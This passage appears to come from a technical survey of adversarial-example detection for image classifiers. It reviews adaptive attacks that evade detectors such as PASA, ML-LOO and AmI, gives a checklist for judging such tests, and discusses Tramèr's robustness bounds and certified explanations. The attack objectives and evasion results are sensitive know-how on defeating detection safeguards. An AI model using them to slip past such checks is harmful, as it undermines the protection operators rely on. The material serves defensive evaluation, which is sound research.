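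One possible defence is to train the explanation method on ADV² images so that its maps for clean and attacked images differ as much as possible. Zhang and colleagues did this with RTS, and ADV² could no longer make the maps match. The explanation method must itself be a trained model, which rules out plain and integrated gradients.

### The 2021 attack on four detectors

An attack that combines two goals in a weighted sum may keep improving one after meeting it, and use up the perturbation budget before meeting the other. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, call this perturbation waste. Their attack works on one goal at a time, whichever the image doesn't yet meet, and tries not to undo progress on the other.

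They used it against four detectors that nobody had yet broken. The table gives the share of images that got the attacker's chosen label and also passed the detector, at a false positive rate of 5%:

| Detector | What it reads | Best attack in the original paper | New attack, budget 0.01 | New attack, budget 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Neuron activity, compared with that of a planted weakness | 2% | 100% | 100% |
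| Dense Layer Analysis | Activity in the classifier's dense layers | at most 13% | 83% | 100% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector | Disagreement between two classifiers | at most 9% | 93% | 100% |
| SPAM | Differences between neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% | 100% |

With the larger budget, the detectors caught nothing. Even with thresholds so strict that half of all clean images would set off the alarm, between 62% and 98% of the attacks got through. (For SPAM, Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the final stage of the detector with a small neural network of their own.)

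None of the four detectors uses explanations, so the result doesn't directly show that explanation-based detectors fail. But the same method can be applied to any detector if the attacker can compute or approximate the gradient of its score, and many attributions allow this. Gaps in the original tests also explain much of the difference between 2% and 100%, and the designers of explanation-based detectors have mostly run their own adaptive tests too.

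### PASA's adaptive test

Bhusal and colleagues tested PASA with three adaptive attacks on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, using 1,000 images and a budget of 0.1. The first adds a penalty for moving away from the clean image's integrated gradients, and the second does the same for its logits. The third combines both:

$$\min_{x^*}\; L_{\text{label}} + c\,\|\mathrm{IG}(x^*) - \mathrm{IG}(x)\|_2 + \|Z(x^*) - Z(x)\|_2.$$

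All of these attacks fooled the classifier every time:

| Attack | Detector's AUC | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 0.98 | 0.065 seconds |
| Also matches the logits | 0.76 | 0.32 seconds |
| Also matches the integrated gradients | 0.75 | 26.21 seconds |
| Matches both | 0.69 | 28.33 seconds |

Bhusal and colleagues describe the AUC of 0.69 as competitive performance against the strongest kind of adversary. It was the highest of the five detectors they ran on the same images. The AUC of MagNet, which rebuilds images with a denoising network, fell from 0.91 to 0.51, although the attack didn't target it.

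They also stress that the full attack takes over 400 times as long as ordinary PGD, which matters if the attacker has to respond to a live camera frame. But someone preparing a printed pattern or a batch of images can wait, and 1,000 images would take about eight hours on one graphics card. Matching the logits alone takes a third of a second and accounts for three-quarters of the total fall in AUC.

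The more serious limitation is that the attack matches the clean image's logits and attribution before noise is added, whereas PASA measures how much an image's logits and attribution change under noise. Two images with the same logits can respond differently to noise, because the response depends on how the network behaves on inputs near each image. A direct test would add a penalty to the attack's objective when either change falls outside the range PASA accepts, averaged over many noise samples.

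Using the clean image's logits as the target also hinders the attack, because those logits put the correct class first and an image that matched them exactly would get the correct label. The attacker would do better to copy the logits of a clean image from the wrong class. Bhusal and colleagues found that the attacked and clean attributions overlapped by only 43%. They take this as evidence that integrated gradients is hard to forge, but some of the difficulty may come from the choice of target. ADV² reached overlaps above 0.5, though with other explanation methods and much larger images.

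On the same network, PASA's AUC was 0.59 against an ordinary attack, PGD limited by $L_2$ distance, compared with 0.69 against the adaptive attack, even though the ordinary attack made much smaller changes. The comparison isn't exact, because Bhusal and colleagues don't say how many of the $L_2$ images fooled the classifier, and an image that didn't may look clean to the detector. Still, an informed attacker could probably get the AUC below 0.69. Bhusal and colleagues also don't report true positive rates for the adaptive attacks, so the share that PASA would catch at a false positive rate of 1% is unknown.

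### ML-LOO's adaptive test

The 2020 conference version of *ML-LOO* includes an adaptive test that the 2019 version lacks. Yang and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would fool the CIFAR-10 ResNet and the detector together, by minimising

$$\|x^* - x\|_2 + c_1 L_{\text{label}} + c_2 L_{\text{det}}.$$

The last term penalises a suspicion score above the detector's threshold, which they set for a false positive rate of 5%. They tried three versions of the detector:

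| Detector | Fooled the classifier | Fooled the detector | Fooled both | Average size of change ($L_2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | | | 0.31 |
| Standard deviation of scores, output layer only | 93% | 100% | 93% | 0.43 |
| Standard deviation of scores, several layers | 52% | 100% | 52% | 1.23 |
| Interquartile range of scores, several layers | 58% | 78% | 36% | 1.07 |

The single-layer detector gives almost no protection. The multi-layer versions force the attacker to make changes more than three times as large. However, Carlini and Wagner needed an average change of only 1.1 to beat the dropout detector on CIFAR-10, and they found that change entirely imperceptible.

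Yang and colleagues conclude that the version with the interquartile range is competitive even under the strongest threat model, but its score of 36% comes from an attack that reduced the standard deviation instead. They couldn't differentiate the interquartile range in the usual way, so they assumed that the two measures are roughly proportional. This is true for normally distributed scores, but attribution scores often include a few extreme values that make the assumption fail. The 52% for the version with the standard deviation is the better guide to how much protection several layers give, because that attack targeted the measure the detector uses.

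The results in the last row may also reflect perturbation waste. The two success rates, 58% and 78%, add up to 136%, and 36% of the images fooled both the classifier and the detector. Every image therefore fooled at least one of them, and 64% fooled only one. In the row above, all of the images got past the detector, but nearly half failed to fool the classifier. Yang and colleagues kept raising the weight on the detector until it flagged no images, which could easily have made the search focus too much on fooling the detector. An attack that balanced the two goals better, such as the one from 2021, might succeed more often.

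A success rate of 36% is also an average over images the attacker didn't choose. An attacker who can pick which image to alter needs only one that works.

### The dispute over AmI

AmI ("Attacks meet Interpretability") is a detector for face recognition that its designers presented at NeurIPS in 2018. It finds the neurons that respond to recognisable features such as eyes and noses, then makes a copy of the network in which those neurons are stronger and others are weaker. It rejects a face if the copy and the original identify it as different people. *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (Ma, Ye and Mehnaz, 2023) reports that the designers claimed to detect at least 90% of Carlini–Wagner attacks and gave detection rates between 85% and 98% for six other attacks.

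*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) concludes that it is not. Carlini picked a wrong identity at random and used only the original network to make a high-confidence adversarial image for it. If AmI rejected the image, Carlini tried again. This eventually succeeded every time, so AmI detected 0% of the final images, while flagging 9.9% of clean ones. Carlini limited perturbations to 0.01, the bound that AmI's designers had said they intended.

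The median number of tries was 25. If every try had the same chance of success, that chance would be about 2.7%, so AmI would have rejected about 97% of individual tries. The designers' 90% for single attempts is therefore compatible with Carlini's 0% for attackers who keep trying. Which figure matters depends on whether the attacker can try in private. With a copy of AmI, the attacker can do so, and failed attempts use only computing time. Otherwise, the attacker would typically set off about 24 alarms before getting through, and an operator who watches for repeated flags could step in.

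Ma and colleagues re-ran AmI and found that its results depended heavily on a setting called $\beta$, which controls how much the copy strengthens the chosen neurons. With the default value of 60, they couldn't reproduce the published detection rates. They matched them exactly by choosing a different $\beta$ for almost every attack:

| Attack | Published rate | Rate with $\beta$ = 60 | $\beta$ that matched the published rate |
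|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (two versions) | 97%, 98% | 19%, 40% | 8, 8 |
| Glasses (two versions) | 85%, 85% | 36%, 44% | 19, 16.5 |
| FGSM | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| BIM | 90% | 61% | 14 |

An operator doesn't know which attack is coming and has to settle on one value.

They then generated 6,705 adversarial images with Carlini's code. With $\beta$ at 60, they confirmed the 0% detection rate. With $\beta$ at 5, they report that AmI caught every image that had evaded it, though their printed results cover only four. They criticise Carlini for using only images that fooled the original network and the copy in the same way. But an attacker wants those images, so a fair test has to let the attacker look for them.

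The new setting, $\beta$ = 5, came after the attack. The images had passed AmI at the default, $\beta$ = 60, and Ma and colleagues don't report repeating the search against the new setting or give its false positive rate. That rate could be high. AmI's code multiplies a neuron's activity by $2.15 - e^{-x/\beta}$, where $x$ measures how active the neuron is. For $x = 5$, the multiplier is 1.23 with the default and 1.78 with $\beta$ = 5. A copy changed this much will probably disagree with the original about more clean faces too. The detection results also changed with the operating system and the software framework, so an operator would need to test AmI on the machine that will run it.

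Carlini showed that an attacker with a copy of AmI can evade it every time at its default setting. Ma and colleagues showed that the images from that attack don't necessarily work at another setting, and that AmI's published rates came from tuning it to each attack. Neither showed that AmI can withstand an attacker who knows its setting, whatever that setting is.

### A checklist for judging an adaptive test

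A good test meets these conditions:

1. The attack penalises the exact quantity that the detector compares with its threshold, including the effect of any noise the detector adds.
2. The attack's target is compatible with the wrong label. A clean image from the wrong class is usually a better model than the original image.
3. The adaptive attack does at least as well as every ordinary attack with the same budget.
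4. The testers tried several objectives and can explain why the failed attacks failed.
5. The detector keeps one setting for all attacks, and the attacker gets to search again after any change to it.
6. The results include the share of images that fool the classifier and the detector together, the size of the change, and the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%.
7. The testers state how many tries the attacker gets, and whether failed tries would raise an alarm.
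8. The data are harder than MNIST.
9. The code is public. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of their ten detectors because the designers hadn't released theirs.

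## What can be proved, and how to check a claimed result

Testing shows only how a detector does against the attacks tried, while a proof can cover every attack within a perturbation budget, including those not yet invented. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proved that one could turn a robust detector into a robust classifier. Robust classifiers are very hard to build, so readers can use this result to spot implausibly strong detection claims. The theorem applies to all detectors, including those that use explanations.

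### From a detector to a classifier

Think of the classifier and the detector as one system that gives each input either a label or a flag. Tramèr counts the system as robust on a clean input $x$, at distance $\epsilon$, if it meets two conditions:

- It gives $x$ the right label and doesn't flag it.
- It gives every input within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ either the right label or a flag.

From this system, Tramèr builds a classifier that never flags anything. Given an input $\hat{x}$, the classifier works as follows:

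1. Run the system on $\hat{x}$. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it flags $\hat{x}$, search the inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the system doesn't flag, and output that input's label.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

This classifier withstands any attack that moves $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$. If the system gives $\hat{x}$ a label, the second condition guarantees that the label is right. If it flags $\hat{x}$, the search can't come back empty, because $x$ itself lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the system accepts it. The search may find some other input $x'$ first, but the triangle inequality limits how far away that input can be:

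$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon.$$

The system didn't flag $x'$, so by the second condition its label is right.

Suppose the input is a single number, the clean value is 10 and $\epsilon$ is 8. The system responds like this:

| Input | Response |
|---|---|
| Below 2 | "clear" |
| From 2 up to 7 | Flag |
| From 7 to 12 | "obstacle" |
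| Above 12, up to 18 | Flag |

Every value within 8 of the clean value, 10, gets either "obstacle" or a flag. If an attacker moves the input to 6, the system flags it and the classifier searches from 2 to 10. The only unflagged values in that range, 7 to 10, all give "obstacle". If the attacker moves the input to 5, the search runs from 1 to 9 and might find 1, which gives "clear". The guarantee therefore covers moves of up to 4, half the original distance.

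For a real image, the search covers thousands of dimensions and is impractical to complete. But the classifier needs no training data beyond what the detector used.

### Checking a published detector

Most papers on detectors don't report robustness in Tramèr's sense, but a reader can estimate it from the usual error rates:

$$\text{implied robust accuracy} \ge 1 - \mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FNR} - \text{clean error}.$$

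FNR is the share of attacks that the detector misses, and clean error is the share of ordinary inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The check then goes like this:

1. Note the norm and the largest perturbation budget $\epsilon$ in the results.
2. Pick one threshold. Take its false positive rate and the lowest true positive rate for any attack within the budget.
3. Work out the implied robust accuracy.
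4. Compare it with the best known classifier at a budget of $\epsilon/2$, on the same data and in the same norm.

A network's measured robustness depends heavily on the norm used to limit the attack. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for testing robustness, reports that a leading network's accuracy is 23.5 percentage points lower under $L_1$ attacks than under $L_\infty$ attacks.

If the implied accuracy is far above that of the best classifier, either the designers have unknowingly made a breakthrough in robust classification, or a better attack will probably defeat the detector. Tramèr applied the check to 14 detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far better than the best then known. The 12 included feature squeezing, as well as detectors by Lee and colleagues (2018), Miller and colleagues (2019) and Raghuram and colleagues (2021) that look for unusual activity inside the network. The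 two exceptions were a noise-based detector by Roth and colleagues (2019) and the attribution-based masking of Jha and colleagues.

| Detector | Data | Budget $\epsilon$ | Implied accuracy at $\epsilon/2$ | Best classifier in Tramèr's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | $L_2$, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
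| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | $L_2$, 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | $L_2$, 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet | $L_\infty$, 2/255 | at least 30% | 55% |

Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the designers had tested only against fixed attacks. Raghuram and colleagues reported a clearly impossible result, good detection on MNIST with an $L_2$ budget of 8.9. That budget is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could swap one digit for another.

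Robust classifiers have improved since 2022, so the check for Lee and colleagues is worth repeating. Their 2018 detection results imply a classifier with at least 81% accuracy at 10/255, and therefore also at 8/255, the usual budget for comparing CIFAR-10 classifiers. At 8/255, the robust networks in *VanillaBench* (2026) reach 27% to 64%, and the highest figure listed in CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* is 71.1%. The record is probably somewhat higher, because CodeSOTA's list omits a network by Bartoldson and colleagues that *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks first. Even so, the implied classifier is about ten percentage points more accurate than the best one on the list, and at a larger budget.

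The check is easy to get wrong if it uses the detection rate for only one attack. PASA, the noise-probe detector by Bhusal and colleagues, is an example. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, with a false positive rate of 5%, it catches only 25.2% of PGD images at a budget of 8/255. An attacker with a budget of 16/255 can make those images too, so the implied robust accuracy at 8/255 is 20% at most, which is not suspicious. Using only PASA's 97.1% detection rate for FGSM images at 16/255 would imply 92% robust accuracy at 8/255, before subtracting the classifier's ordinary errors. PASA passes the check because it misses so many weak attacks, so passing does not show that it is a good detector.

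### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't rule out a good, fast detector, because the classifier it constructs from one is too slow to run. If slow classifiers can be far more robust than fast ones, a high implied accuracy would not be surprising. Tramèr doubts that they can, because adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images. The shortfall on new images therefore seems to come from too little data rather than too little computation.

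*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) weakens that argument slightly. It proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some tasks a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input can withstand attacks that defeat every defender with a fixed model. But those tasks were constructed for the proof, and they involve generating answers rather than classifying inputs.

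Tramèr's definition is also strict about attackers. A detector fails it if even one undetected adversarial input exists within the budget, although finding that input might take longer than any attacker has. Gluch and colleagues limit the computing power of both sides. For classification, they prove that at least one of two things exists, provided the task isn't too hard to learn:

- a defence of size $S$ that withstands every attacker smaller than roughly $\sqrt{S}$
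- an attack of size $S$ that fools every defender smaller than roughly $\sqrt{S}$.

Ignoring constants, a defender with a trillion operations would be safe only from attackers with fewer than a million. The result doesn't show which case applies to photographs. It also wouldn't certify a decision to discard an input, because the defence only has to flag a batch of adversarial inputs at a noticeably different rate from a natural batch, even if it flags the wrong inputs.

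The check also needs a false positive rate and a true positive rate at the same threshold, so it can't assess a detector with only a published AUC. It doesn't cover patches either, so it can't be applied to the high detection rates that Jha and colleagues reported for them. Suppose the size of a change is the number of pixels in one continuous patch. Moving a 50-pixel patch from one corner to another changes two separate areas, so the distance between the two images isn't defined, and the triangle inequality fails.

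### Why a changed label forces a changed explanation

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020) argue in favour of explanations in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*. Their argument covers attribution methods whose scores, like those of integrated gradients, add up to the change in output from the baseline. Sarpong and Commey call this property completeness.

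Let $f_c$ be the raw score for class $c$ and $\phi_c$ the attribution for that class. An attack turns $x$, with the right label $y$, into $x^*$, with the wrong label $t$. Then

$$\tfrac12\Big(\|\phi_y(x^*) - \phi_y(x)\|_1 + \|\phi_t(x^*) - \phi_t(x)\|_1\Big) \;\ge\; \tfrac12\big(f_y(x) - f_t(x)\big).$$

The left side is the average change in the two explanations, and the right side is half of the correct class's lead on the clean input. The proof applies the inequality from the previous section twice, once to the fall in the score for $y$ and once to the rise in the score for $t$. Since $t$ now scores higher than $y$, the fall and the rise must add up to at least the lead that $y$ had on the clean input.

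In the four-pixel classifier, let the "obstacle" score be $z/2$ and the "clear" score $-z/2$. On the clean image $z$ is 3, so "obstacle" leads by 3 and the bound is 1.5. The attack with a budget of 0.1 changes the attributions for "obstacle" from (1, −0.5, 1.5, −0.5) to (0.5, −1, 1, −1), a total change of 2. The attributions for "clear" also change by 2, so the average over the two classes is 2, which is above the bound.

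Zhang and colleagues showed that an attack can keep an explanation almost unchanged, but their attack preserved the explanation for only one class. Boopathy and colleagues found that preserving the explanations for two classes at once is much harder. Their attacks on CIFAR-10 tried to keep class activation maps as close as possible to the clean ones. From their figures, a 60% larger budget altered the smallest achievable change in the maps by about 9% when the attack had to preserve one map, but by only about 3% when it had to preserve two. The lower bound on this change is fairly tight: on a small CIFAR-10 network, the median change was 4.36, compared with 3.54 for the bound.

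The bound compares $x^*$ with $x$, but a detector receives only $x^*$. An explanation can change greatly and still look normal. The image (0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3) appeared in the first section as a genuine "clear" image, and an attacker with a budget of 0.2 can turn the clean "obstacle" image into exactly that image. The average change in the explanations is then 3, twice the bound, but no detector could distinguish the attacked image from the genuine one. A real photograph has too many pixels for an attacker to match another image exactly, but Zhang and colleagues produced attacked images whose maps closely matched those of unrelated photographs.

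A detector could use the previous camera frame in place of the original, and the bound would roughly apply if that frame was clean and the scene has barely changed. But the bound follows entirely from changes in the class scores, which the detector could compare directly without computing an explanation. PASA compares an input with a noisy copy of it, and for that pair the bound guarantees a change in the explanation only if the noise alters the label. PASA's own derivation covers only one-layer networks.

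The bound is more useful during training, when the clean image and the right label are available. Boopathy and colleagues trained classifiers to keep their explanations stable under attack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, one version classified 29% of 200 attacked images correctly, compared with 17% for the same network with ordinary adversarial training. When they stabilised only the explanation for the right class, accuracy was 6.5%. These networks were small, and their accuracy was far below the current best.

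### What certified explanations guarantee

*EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) proves that an attacker who changes a few words of a text can't always keep the explanation from revealing them. The method needs a classifier that runs the same network on many random subsets of the words, with the rest masked, and takes a majority vote. A word scores highly if the network tends to predict the winning label from subsets that contain it.

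If an attacker changes the label by altering at most $T$ words, the certificate guarantees that at least $r$ of the altered words are among the $e$ words with the highest scores. This is because the attacker can change a subset's vote only if the subset contains an altered word. In a text of 100 words, with 20 in each subset, three altered words affect about 49% of the subsets. To change the label, the attacker has to switch many of those subsets to the wrong label, which raises the scores of the altered words. The guaranteed share of altered words grows as $e$ increases and shrinks as the attacker alters more words.

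This guarantee can't certify that a discarded input was adversarial, because it assumes that an attack has succeeded, and the method lists top words for clean texts too. Wang and Jia also calculate $r$ from the votes on the clean text, which an operator who receives an altered text doesn't have. In their experiments, deleting the top 10% of words changed the label of 98% of attacked film reviews but also of 60% of clean ones, so the list alone is a poor detector. It would be more useful for showing a reviewer where to look once an input has been flagged.

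Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify the heat map itself. They add random noise to an image 100 times, compute an attribution for each copy and mark the top-scoring pixels as important. If a pixel gets the same mark in clearly more than 75% of the copies, no change smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.75)$$

in $L_2$ distance can alter its mark in the smoothed map. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.15$, the radius is 0.10. The certificate holds with 99.9% confidence, and pixels with less consistent marks get no guarantee.

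That radius is tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 224-by-224 colour image by 8/255 moves the image an $L_2$ distance of about 12, roughly 120 times the radius. At the input layer, integrated gradients and plain gradients have almost no pixels certified, although many of the detectors in earlier sections rely on them. Layer-wise relevance propagation does much better, as does RISE, which averages the classifier's outputs over random masks.

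A stable map would stop an attacker from provoking needless discards by disturbing the explanation, at least within the radius. But a detector that looks for disturbed explanations needs attacks to change the map, and Anani and colleagues guarantee that it stays the same.

The closest thing to a certified discard decision uses no explanation. Tramèr also proved the theorem in reverse, showing that a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ yields a detector robust at $\epsilon$. The detector flags an input if any other input within $\epsilon/2$ of it gets a different label. If an attacker moves a clean input by up to $\epsilon$ and gets a wrong label, the midpoint between the two inputs is within $\epsilon/2$ of both. The classifier's robustness ensures that the midpoint keeps the right label, so the detector flags the attack. Checking every nearby input is again too slow, but for some classifiers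 a fast method can certify that no nearby input gets a different label, and the detector can flag any input that the method fails to certify.

One such classifier has a certified accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255. Used this way with an exact search, it would give a detector with the same certified accuracy at 8/255. Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021) built a fast detector that reaches 37% at 8/255. However, the detector built from the classifier is guaranteed to accept and correctly label only 39% of clean images, so in the worst case the controller would lose most of its inputs even when nobody was attacking.
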